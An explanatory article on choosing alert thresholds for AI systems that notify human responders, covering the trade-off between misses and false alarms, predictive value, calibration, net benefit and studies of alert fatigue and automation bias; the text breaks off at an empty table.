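# Choosing between missed events and false alarms when AI alerts human responders

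## Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems monitor calls, images or patient records for rare emergencies and alert a human responder, who decides whether to act. Examples include software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, cameras that detect wildfire smoke, hospital programs that flag patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and sensors that report gunfire to the police. All of these systems make errors. A miss is a real event that triggers no alert, and a false alarm is an alert sent when there is no event. With a given model, operators can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

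The trade-off exists because the model outputs a number, but the system must either send an alert or not. For each case (one phone call, one camera image, one hourly update of a patient's record), the model computes a score that rises the more the case resembles real events. The operator chooses an alert threshold, and the system sends an alert whenever the score reaches it. Raising the threshold reduces both true and false alerts, and lowering it increases both.

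### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of non-events that don't. The miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus specificity. A system's operating point is its miss rate and false alarm rate at a given threshold.

A hypothetical system processes 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are real events. Its operator is choosing between a lower threshold (setting A) and a higher one (setting B).

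| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% |
| Specificity | 97% | 99.5% |
| True alerts | 850 | 700 |
| Misses | 150 | 300 |
| False alarms | 2,970 | 495 |
| All alerts | 3,820 | 1,195 |
| Share of alerts that are real events | 22% | 59% |

The last row is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are for real events. It is the figure closest to the responder's experience, because sensitivity is a share of events and specificity is a share of non-events, and nobody knows which a case is when the alert arrives.

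A specificity of 97% sounds excellent, yet nearly four in five of setting A's alerts are false. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the event is among everything the system monitors. Here it is 1%, so there are 99 non-events for every event, and a 3% error rate on that many non-events swamps the 850 true alerts. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

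Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, illustrate the formula with a case one of them had dealt with. An 18-year-old student gave blood and then received a letter saying that her HIV screening test was repeatedly reactive. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. But only about 2 in 10,000 students like her carried the virus, so even after the positive result, the chance that she was infected was around 4%. An alerting system's PPV also falls when it is used where events are rarer. If events were ten times rarer, at 100 in 100,000, setting A would send 85 true alerts and 2,997 false ones. Its PPV would fall below 3%, although its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged.

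The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. In *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm*, Valik, Ward and colleagues (2023) tested the program SepsisFinder on 26,550 past admissions to Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Almost 10% of the admissions involved sepsis, but the program recalculated each patient's score as often as hourly, and only about 1 in 100 of those screenings counted as an event. A system's PPV per patient can therefore differ considerably from its PPV per alert. *P-WIN deployment*, an account of a warning system in a children's intensive care unit, defines both measures, along with the number of alerts per patient per day.

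The choice between A and B depends on the difference between the columns. Moving from B to A finds 150 more events and adds 2,475 false alarms, or 16.5 for each extra event. Setting A averages only 3.5 false alarms per real event across all its alerts, so an operator who looks only at that average will badly underestimate how many false alarms come with the extra 150 events.

Each additional detection tends to bring more false alarms as the threshold falls. At the strictest of three thresholds, SepsisFinder caught 20% of sepsis episodes with a PPV of 28.6%. At the middle one it caught 42% with a PPV of 19.7%, and at the loosest 85% with a PPV of 9.2%. Based on the alarm counts that Valik and colleagues report, moving from the strictest to the middle threshold added about 5.5 false alarms for each additional episode caught, and moving from the middle to the loosest added about 15.6.

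### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's sensitivity (vertical axis) against its false alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. Setting A is the point with a 3% false alarm rate and 85% sensitivity, and setting B has a 0.5% false alarm rate and 70% sensitivity. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. Only a better model or better input data moves the curve itself towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is high and false alarms are few.

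Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate events from non-events perfectly. SepsisFinder's AUROC was 0.950, but at 85% sensitivity about nine in ten of its alarms were false.

Researchers disagree about whether that makes the AUROC misleading for rare events. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that it does, and compare two made-up hospital scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93 and, at 85% sensitivity, a PPV of about 11%, which means 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. The other has an AUROC of only 0.88, but at 70% sensitivity its PPV is 30% and it sends six alerts a day. They consider the second more usable. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive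 AI models to support medical decisions*, reply to this kind of criticism that the AUROC properly measures how well a model separates events from non-events at any base rate. In their view, it was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors, and no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful. An operator can accept both positions by using the AUROC to help compare models but not to choose a model's alert threshold.

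### The cost rule

To pick a point on the curve, the operator has to say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that a case has probability *p* of being a real event. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Sending an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

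(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the system should alert even on a case that is 95% likely to be nothing. Elkan (2001) derives the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stresses that treating a case as an event can be the best action even when it probably isn't one.

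In the invented system, 2,625 cases trigger an alert under setting A but not under setting B, and 150 of them (5.7%) are events. That is above the 4.8% the rule requires when a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, so the extra alerts are worth sending. The totals agree with the rule. Counting each false alarm as one unit and each miss as 20, A's errors add up to 5,970 and B's to 6,495. A may still not be the best threshold. The 5.7% is an average, and if the least likely of the extra cases fall below 4.8%, some threshold between A and B would do better than either.

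The two costs must be measured from the same baseline, and "cost" here covers any harm, such as lost time, injury or a crew out of position. A true alert also sends out a crew, so C_miss is the difference between the cost of missing an event and the cost of catching it, including the response. Elkan found this kind of baseline mistake in a published data set on bank loans. Its cost table assigned the bank a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although no money changes hands in either case.

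C_false depends on what people do in response to an alert. It is low if someone only glances at a screen, and higher if an ambulance sets out at full speed. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) accounts for this in medicine's version of the rule, which has two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a further test in between. Similarly, a system that has a person or second model check its alerts before they reach the responder can use a lower threshold for sending alerts to that first check.

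### Why the score has to be a real probability

The cost rule compares *p* with a number, so it works only if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of cases with a score of 5% turn out to be events. The ROC curve does not test calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the curve unchanged, but no score could then reach a 4.8% threshold. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on decisions with unequal costs, states that the rule requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases.

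*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models that predict heart disease over ten years, with almost identical AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the same 20% threshold, the first flagged 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and the second flagged 206, because the second overestimated risk. An operator who switched from the first model to the second and kept the same threshold would have unintentionally nearly doubled the workload.

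Models trained on rare events often produce inflated scores, because developers give the few real events extra weight so that the models learn from them. *Structured MOAKS-based MRI features for predicting medial joint space narrowing progression* studies models that predict worsening knee arthritis. Their average predicted risk was 43 to 44% in a group where 9.3% got worse. A simple statistical correction brought the average down to about 11%.

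Elkan proves that an exact correction exists when only the base rate has changed, meaning that events and non-events each look the same in the new setting as in the old. The correction multiplies the odds for each case by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old. Suppose developers trained a model on equal numbers of events and non-events, and the operator runs it where 1% of cases are events. A score of 50% then means a real probability of 1%. The 4.8% threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 83%, and an operator who entered 4.8% instead would get an alert for almost every case.

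*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) also describes an empirical way round the problem, which is to try many thresholds on past cases, add up the errors at each, weighted by seriousness, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. The result can differ noticeably from the theoretical threshold. Van Calster and colleagues applied both methods to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, weighting a miss nine times as heavily as a false positive. The theoretical threshold was 10%, but the model underestimated risk in this group of patients, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, and the threshold with the lowest total was a predicted risk of 6%. The search needs enough past events to be reliable, and systems for rare emergencies tend to lack them.

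### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way of scoring whole systems by the same logic in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, credits a system for each true alert and subtracts a discounted amount for each false one:

Net benefit = (true alerts ÷ N) − (false alarms ÷ N) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

N is the number of cases, and *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest probability at which the decision-maker would act. The fraction *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) equals C_false ÷ C_miss. When *t* is 1/21, the fraction is 1/20, so 20 false alarms offset one true alert.

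This gives 0.00850 − 0.02970 ÷ 20, or about 0.0070, for setting A and 0.00700 − 0.00495 ÷ 20, or about 0.0068, for setting B. The unit is true alerts per case, so over 100,000 cases setting A is worth the same as finding 702 events with no false alarms, and setting B is worth 675. On the same scale, alerting on every case scores minus 3,950, far below the zero for having no system and sending no alerts.

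The ranking depends on the cost ratio:

| False alarms that one miss is worth | Threshold probability *t* | Net benefit of A, per 100,000 cases | Net benefit of B, per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 256 | 601 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 553 | 651 |
| 16.5 | 5.7% | 670 | 670 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 702 | 675 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 791 | 690 |

A decision curve plots such figures across a range of *t*. The curves for A and B cross where one miss is worth 16.5 false alarms, which is the number of extra false alarms A raises for each extra event it finds. Anyone who thinks a miss is worth fewer false alarms than that should prefer B.

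In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) accept that judging how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is subjective, but say people can usually name a reasonable range. For example, a urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. The urologist can imagine colleagues using 6 or 7%, considers anything under 5% unjustifiable, and doubts that many patients would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. If one option performs best across that whole range, nobody needs to settle the exact threshold.

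Evaluating a system without choosing a cost ratio still implies one. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Setting A is 96.9% accurate, while a system that never sent an alert would be 99% accurate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. The Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), another popular measure, errs in the opposite direction. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising it amounts to setting the threshold at the base rate, which is 1% for the invented system. This treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms.

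### Four ways of choosing a threshold

Operators usually set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms one miss is worth, capping misses, capping workload, or keeping the supplier's default.

Starting from a cost ratio follows directly from the theory, but it is hard to get people to agree on the ratio. Van Calster and colleagues report that, for the ovarian tumour model, clinicians in different countries put the reasonable threshold for more extensive surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon using 40% accepts 1.5.

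A ceiling on misses is a rule such as "we must catch at least 85% of events". It is easy to explain and to defend after a disaster, and SepsisFinder's loosest threshold came from a target of this kind. But it doesn't limit false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for it in decision theory, because the same sensitivity target can require very different thresholds depending on the specificity and the base rate. At the 1% base rate, the invented system's operator must accept 16.5 false alarms for each event caught beyond B's total to reach 85% sensitivity. If events are ten times rarer, that number rises to 166.5.

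When workload is capped, the operator works out how many alerts the staff can handle and raises the threshold until the system sends no more than that. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend estimating the number of alerts per day for every 100 patients and discussing it with the people who will respond. In their experience, too many alerts wear staff out, while too few leave them unfamiliar with the procedure. A team that can check 1,200 alerts per 100,000 cases could use setting B, but setting A would need more than three times the staff. Flores and colleagues explain that under a strict quota, whether a case gets attention depends on what else came in. On a busy day, the system would pass over cases that it would have flagged on a quiet one.

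Keeping the supplier's default threshold takes no effort, but it means adopting a base rate, a population and a weighting of misses against false alarms from somewhere else. The World Health Organization (WHO) found that the accuracy of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis varied substantially between places, even with the same product and threshold, and concluded that each setting has to calibrate its own threshold. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists strategies for doing so that range from a full research study, through repeated adjustment, to "set and forget". An operator who inherits a default can at least work out what it implies and ask whether local staff agree. If the scores are calibrated, for example, a threshold of 20% implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

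All four methods, and all the arithmetic above, assume that the responder acts on every alert and does nothing extra when there is no alert. Vickers and colleagues say that net benefit assumes patients have the biopsy only if their risk is above the agreed threshold, and they concede that real practice is messier. For the invented system, this means assuming that a responder who has learned that 78% of alerts are false acts on the next one as readily as a responder for whom the figure is 41%.

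## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

In experiments, people tend to respond to an alarm more slowly, or ignore it, after many false alarms. Researchers call this alert fatigue. But people also follow a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Much of the research concerns simpler machines than current AI systems, such as heart monitors and air traffic software, and several of the experiments used students as responders. How far a result applies to a dispatcher or a fire captain therefore depends on the study's design.

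### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed workplaces such as automated factories, airliner cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor alerts a human operator. They used signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that the ROC curve comes from. The alarm and the operator form two detectors in series. The alarm goes off when something looks abnormal, and the operator then decides whether the alarm is right. Each has its own threshold, and each produces both misses and false alarms.

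If the operator looks only when the alarm sounds, an event has to pass both detectors to get a response:

Sensitivity of the pair = sensitivity of the alarm × share of true alerts on which the responder acts

This changes the comparison between the two settings of the invented system. Setting A sends 850 true alerts and setting B sends 700, so responders find more events under A if they act on the same share of true alerts under both. If they act on 95% of the true alerts under B, they have to act on at least 78% under A to find as many events. If A's extra false alarms push the share below that, responders find fewer events with A's lower threshold than with B's, even though the model detects more.

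People who check automated alarms can improve on the automation by weeding out false alarms, but they don't always. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a 2010 study in which people second-guessed even highly reliable automation. The people and the automation together did worse than the automation would have alone.

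### Matching the response rate to the alarm's reliability

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment that varied how often alarms were true and recorded how often, how fast and how accurately people responded. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. If they expected 60% of alarms to be true, they responded to roughly 60% of them. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

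When nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one, all-or-none is the better strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The loss is larger when misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, acting is justified when the chance that an alert is true exceeds 4.8%, and alerts from both settings of the invented system are well above that.

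If responders purely matched their response rate to the share of alerts that are real, the ranking of the two settings would reverse. Under A, 22% of alerts are real, so a responder would act on 22% of them and reach about 189 of the 850 events that triggered an alert. Under B, the responder would act on 59% of alerts and reach about 410 of 700. This is a worst case, because most responders can check something, such as a camera image or the caller's answer to a question, before they decide.

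Matching seems to be a habit more than a considered policy. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports experiments with money at stake in which people matched even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Many of the matchers agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once the researchers described that strategy. Matchers also scored lower than all-or-none choosers on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. This suggests that an explicit instruction to act on every alert could recover some of the lost responses, although the experiments involved bets rather than alarms.

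Responders to rare emergencies also have a harder time learning how reliable the alerts are than participants in an alarm experiment, who get many alarms in a short session. If 22% of alerts are real, there is about an 8% chance that a new responder's first ten alerts will all be false, and the responder could reasonably conclude that the system never works. At setting B's PPV of 59%, the chance of ten false alerts in a row is less than 1 in 5,000.

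*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) tested how PPV affects the speed of people's responses. It is one of the main sources for the claim that people respond more slowly when most warnings are false. Hospital researchers later tried to confirm this claim at the bedside.

### Nurses and bedside monitors

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital. Half of the sessions took place in intensive care, with children whose heart or lungs were failing, and half on a general ward. The monitors sounded when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen went outside set limits, and most of these alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone. The message contained the room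 number and the word "monitor", but nothing about the patient's condition.

The researchers called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care were actionable, and 1.0% of those on the ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the two hours before it.

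| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward | Time by which nurses had responded to 75% of alarms, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The modelled times come from a statistical model that the researchers fitted to 647 alarms. In both units, the two busier groups differed significantly from the quietest group, but not from each other. The last column shows the observed data for the ward, where the slowdown was concentrated in the slowest responses. With 80 or more recent alarms, the median response took 8.3 minutes, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes in the quietest group, but a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

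Alert fatigue would explain this pattern, but so might differences in how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for either, and a patient who sets off many alarms may also create a lot of other work. Some of the delay may also have been sensible, because a nurse who has found nothing wrong behind 80 alarms from one child has good reason to expect the next to be similar. The nurses knew they were on camera, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster.

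The study included too few alarms that mattered to show whether nurses responded to them late. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that a nurse who had just rescued a patient would respond faster to that patient's later alarms, but they had too few such cases to test this. Actionable alarms were also scarce in a larger study published in 2017. Becker's Hospital Review reported that researchers recorded 551 hours of care involving 38 nurses and 100 children. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the nurses' adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

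### Doctors and repeated alerts

Alert fatigue could mean that people have too many alerts to sort through, or that they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations that were due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

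For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. For each increase of five percentage points in a clinician's share of repeats, the likelihood of acceptance was 10% lower. Acceptance did not depend on how many patients or visits a clinician had.

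Both figures are for the care reminders, and the study provides much less evidence about drug warnings. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. The estimated effect of repeats was similar in size for drug warnings, but not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped noticing alerts. They tracked six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. It probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. However, Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

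If responders tire of an alert simply because it is old, raising the threshold won't restore their attention for long. If they tire of it because it repeats, the operator can suppress the repeats and leave the threshold alone. Suppressing repeats is especially relevant to a program such as SepsisFinder, which rescores the same patient as often as every hour. The operator would still need a rule for sending a second alert when a patient gets worse.

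Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not randomly assign alerts, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. They also did not review whether each rejection was a mistake. Clinicians often have information that the software lacks, so a low acceptance rate can mean that they are correctly rejecting poor alerts.

### Compliance and reliance

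The psychologist Joachim Meyer pointed out that people respond to the absence of an alert as well as to its arrival. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action that an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing as long as there is no alert. A homeowner complies with a smoke detector by leaving the house when it sounds, and relies on it by going to sleep without checking the stove, trusting that it would sound if there were a fire.

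In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, because they make an alert less likely to mean a real event, and misses should reduce reliance, because they make it riskier to stop watching when there is no alert. A system that never misses but often gives false alarms would then warrant low compliance and complete reliance.

When events are rare, responders develop the two tendencies from very unequal experience of the system's errors. Under setting A, 78% of alerts are false, but only 150 of the 96,180 cases without an alert (0.16%) are events. Under setting B, 0.30% of cases without an alert are events, even though B misses three events in ten. Responders therefore see false alarms constantly but hardly ever learn of a miss, and they may never learn of some misses. They could learn to distrust the alerts and to assume that no alert means no event, whatever the system's sensitivity.

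### Testing the distinction in the laboratory

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), the technical report behind a 2007 journal article, tested whether missed events and false alarms have separate effects. The researchers paid 32 students to do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when they judged that its value had left a safe range.

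After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and a fault occurred in half of them. One group had no alarm. The other three each had a different voice alarm, which was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each imperfect alarm was right in 60% of trials. The researchers told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red at the end of each trial to show whether their answer was right.

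| Group | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Detection score (*d*′) | Average time to report a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | n/a | n/a | n/a | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

A higher detection score, *d*′, means that the students separated faults from normal readings better. Students with the false-alarm-prone system were less accurate and slower than students with no alarm. Students with the miss-prone system did not differ significantly from those with no alarm.

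False alarms clearly reduced compliance, but the students still paid attention to the alerts, agreeing with 93% of the true ones and 35% of the false ones. They seem to have checked the gauge before answering, which would explain the delay. This differs from probability matching, because the gauge let them tell true alarms from false ones. Misses had no such effect on compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students reacted in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm.

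The more surprising result is that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a fault, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues checked whether they did by measuring errors in the joystick task during the seconds before any fault or alarm. The average error was 243 in the false-alarm-prone group and 182 in the miss-prone group, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the other two groups the averages were 98 and 131. The students with frequent false alarms were evidently watching the gauge even when the alarm was silent.

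Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. One explanation they offer is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until later, if ever, so false alarms lower their trust in the whole system. Another is that the group with false alarms heard far more alarms, and the sound may have been distracting. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

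This conclusion should be applied to emergencies with care. Dixon and colleagues compared how the two errors affected students' performance, not how much harm each would cause outside the laboratory. Their students also caught 95% of the faults that the miss-prone alarm failed to report, because they knew it missed faults and because a fault occurred in every second trial. A nurse or forest lookout who has seen nothing happen for weeks is unlikely to watch as closely, and so will usually miss an event that the system misses.

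Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested student pilots with a system that warned of nearby aircraft. More false alerts reduced compliance, as expected, but the pilots did better on their other task, and misses hurt performance. Some experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance slightly. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is fairly consistent, but their effect on reliance seems to vary with the task.

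### Air traffic controllers who did not ignore alerts

Researchers often call the loss of compliance after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. The best-known evidence against it comes from working air traffic controllers. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied a system that warns controllers when two aircraft may be about to come too close. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities and recorded whether each alert was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft changed course, and whether the aircraft actually came too close.

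Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers had learned to distrust them. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss or delay more responses to true ones, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often at those facilities. Controllers had often begun to deal with the conflict before the alert sounded.

That early action probably explains much of the result. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar continuously, so they have their own evidence about whether an alert is true. An off-duty fire captain who gets a phone alert about smoke 40 kilometres away has no such evidence. Ruskin and colleagues attribute the absence of a cry-wolf effect to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task, and add that false alerts may sometimes even improve their awareness of the traffic. Early action also complicates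 the count of false alerts. Ruskin and colleagues note that if a controller resolves a conflict before the alarm sounds, the alarm counts as false even though the danger had been real.

The study compared only five facilities, and the comparison would not have revealed a slowdown if false alerts had affected every controller by a similar amount. It also did not cover very high false alarm rates. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes an airspace in West Africa where 313 of the 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months were false. Controllers who keep responding when about half of the alerts are true might not respond when almost all of them are false.

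Estimates for the United States also differ. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on how many alerts controllers responded to, so the figures can't show whether controllers overlooked any true alerts.

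Ruskin and colleagues cite evidence that controllers are not immune to unreliable alarms. In a 2010 experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman, both false alarms and misses seriously harmed controllers' performance. Ruskin and colleagues also report that some air traffic staff have turned alarms off. The most serious example in their review is the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010. The crew's gas alarm had been inhibited for a year so that false alarms would not wake people at night. Measuring how fast people respond to alerts would not detect this form of alert fatigue, because there are no alerts left to respond to.

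### Radiologists and doctors who followed wrong advice

Automation bias is the opposite failure. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied it in radiologists reading breast X-rays. According to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Next to each image they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong.

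Inside Precision Medicine reported that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for almost 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but for fewer than 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, fell from 82% to 45.5%, so experience gave only partial protection.

These figures compare how the radiologists did with correct and incorrect advice, but not how they would have done with none, so part of the gap may be the benefit of correct suggestions rather than the harm of incorrect ones. The task also differs from responding to an alert, because a radiologist has to categorize every mammogram and a suggestion came with each one, whereas a dispatcher may go days without an alert.

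Another mammography experiment, which recorded where radiologists looked, is closer to Meyer's idea of reliance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. They were also less likely to look directly at the cancer, and looked for less time when they did. The drop in sensitivity therefore came partly from less thorough searching, and not only from radiologists seeing the cancer and deferring to the AI.

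The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training prevents automation bias. The researchers recruited doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's advice was free of errors, while the researchers had inserted serious medical errors into the other group's. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice.

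The doctors with access to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their average score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, according to Patel, who summarised the trial in the newsletter *AI-Rx* and says the errors affected three of the six cases. The share of doctors with a correct first-choice diagnosis was also 18.3 percentage points lower.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between doctors who happen to use AI differently. Wrong advice lowered the scores of trained doctors even though they were free to ignore it. But both groups had access to AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether doctors would have done better without it. GPT-4o was an older model by then, but this matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The error rate is a more important difference from an emergency service.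 Advice that is wrong half the time should make people suspicious fairly quickly, but the doctors saw only six cases and had little chance to notice.

### The difficulty of studying rare events

Researchers can randomly assign alarms in a laboratory, but to get enough data they have to make events common, as Dixon and colleagues did by putting a fault in half of their trials. Studies in real workplaces keep the true base rate but rarely capture enough real events. In the 2017 nursing study, an actionable alarm came about once every 11 hours of recording. If a change in the threshold reduced the share of real alerts that nurses act on from 90% to 80%, researchers would need about 200 real alerts under each threshold to detect it, by a standard sample size calculation. Collecting those alerts would take roughly 2,200 hours of recording per threshold.

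Most workplace studies measure how often staff respond to alerts overall, without separating real events from false alarms. This rate can make a service look worse or better than it is. Staff who respond to fewer alerts may have become better at recognising false ones, while a service with a steady response rate may be dismissing real events and responding to false alarms in equal numbers. The evidence from professionals shows that their behaviour depends on the alerts they receive, but it is not strong enough to predict how many real emergencies they would miss at a given threshold.

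### Why one person can do both

The same person can both ignore alerts and follow them too readily, as the distinction between compliance and reliance shows. A radiologist can dismiss most of a program's marks as false while searching less carefully wherever it has marked nothing.

Research suggests that people who use automated aids need less evidence of their own to act after an alert, and more when the aid reports nothing. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier findings that people make this adjustment in the right direction but by too little. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* likewise notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help. How much people should adjust depends on how good the aid is, which responders may not know.

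In the invented system, an alert under setting A is about 28 times as likely for an event as for a non-event (85% against 3%), so it should multiply the responder's odds that the event is real by 28. Under setting B, it should multiply them by 140 (70% against 0.5%). Suppose a responder doesn't know which setting is in use and multiplies the odds by 50 after every alert. The responder should again act when the chance of an event is above 4.8%. The responder also has some evidence against an event, such as a calm caller, that is independent of the system's errors.

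| | Strength of the evidence against an event | Chance of an event as the responder sees it | Actual chance | What the responder does | What the responder should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
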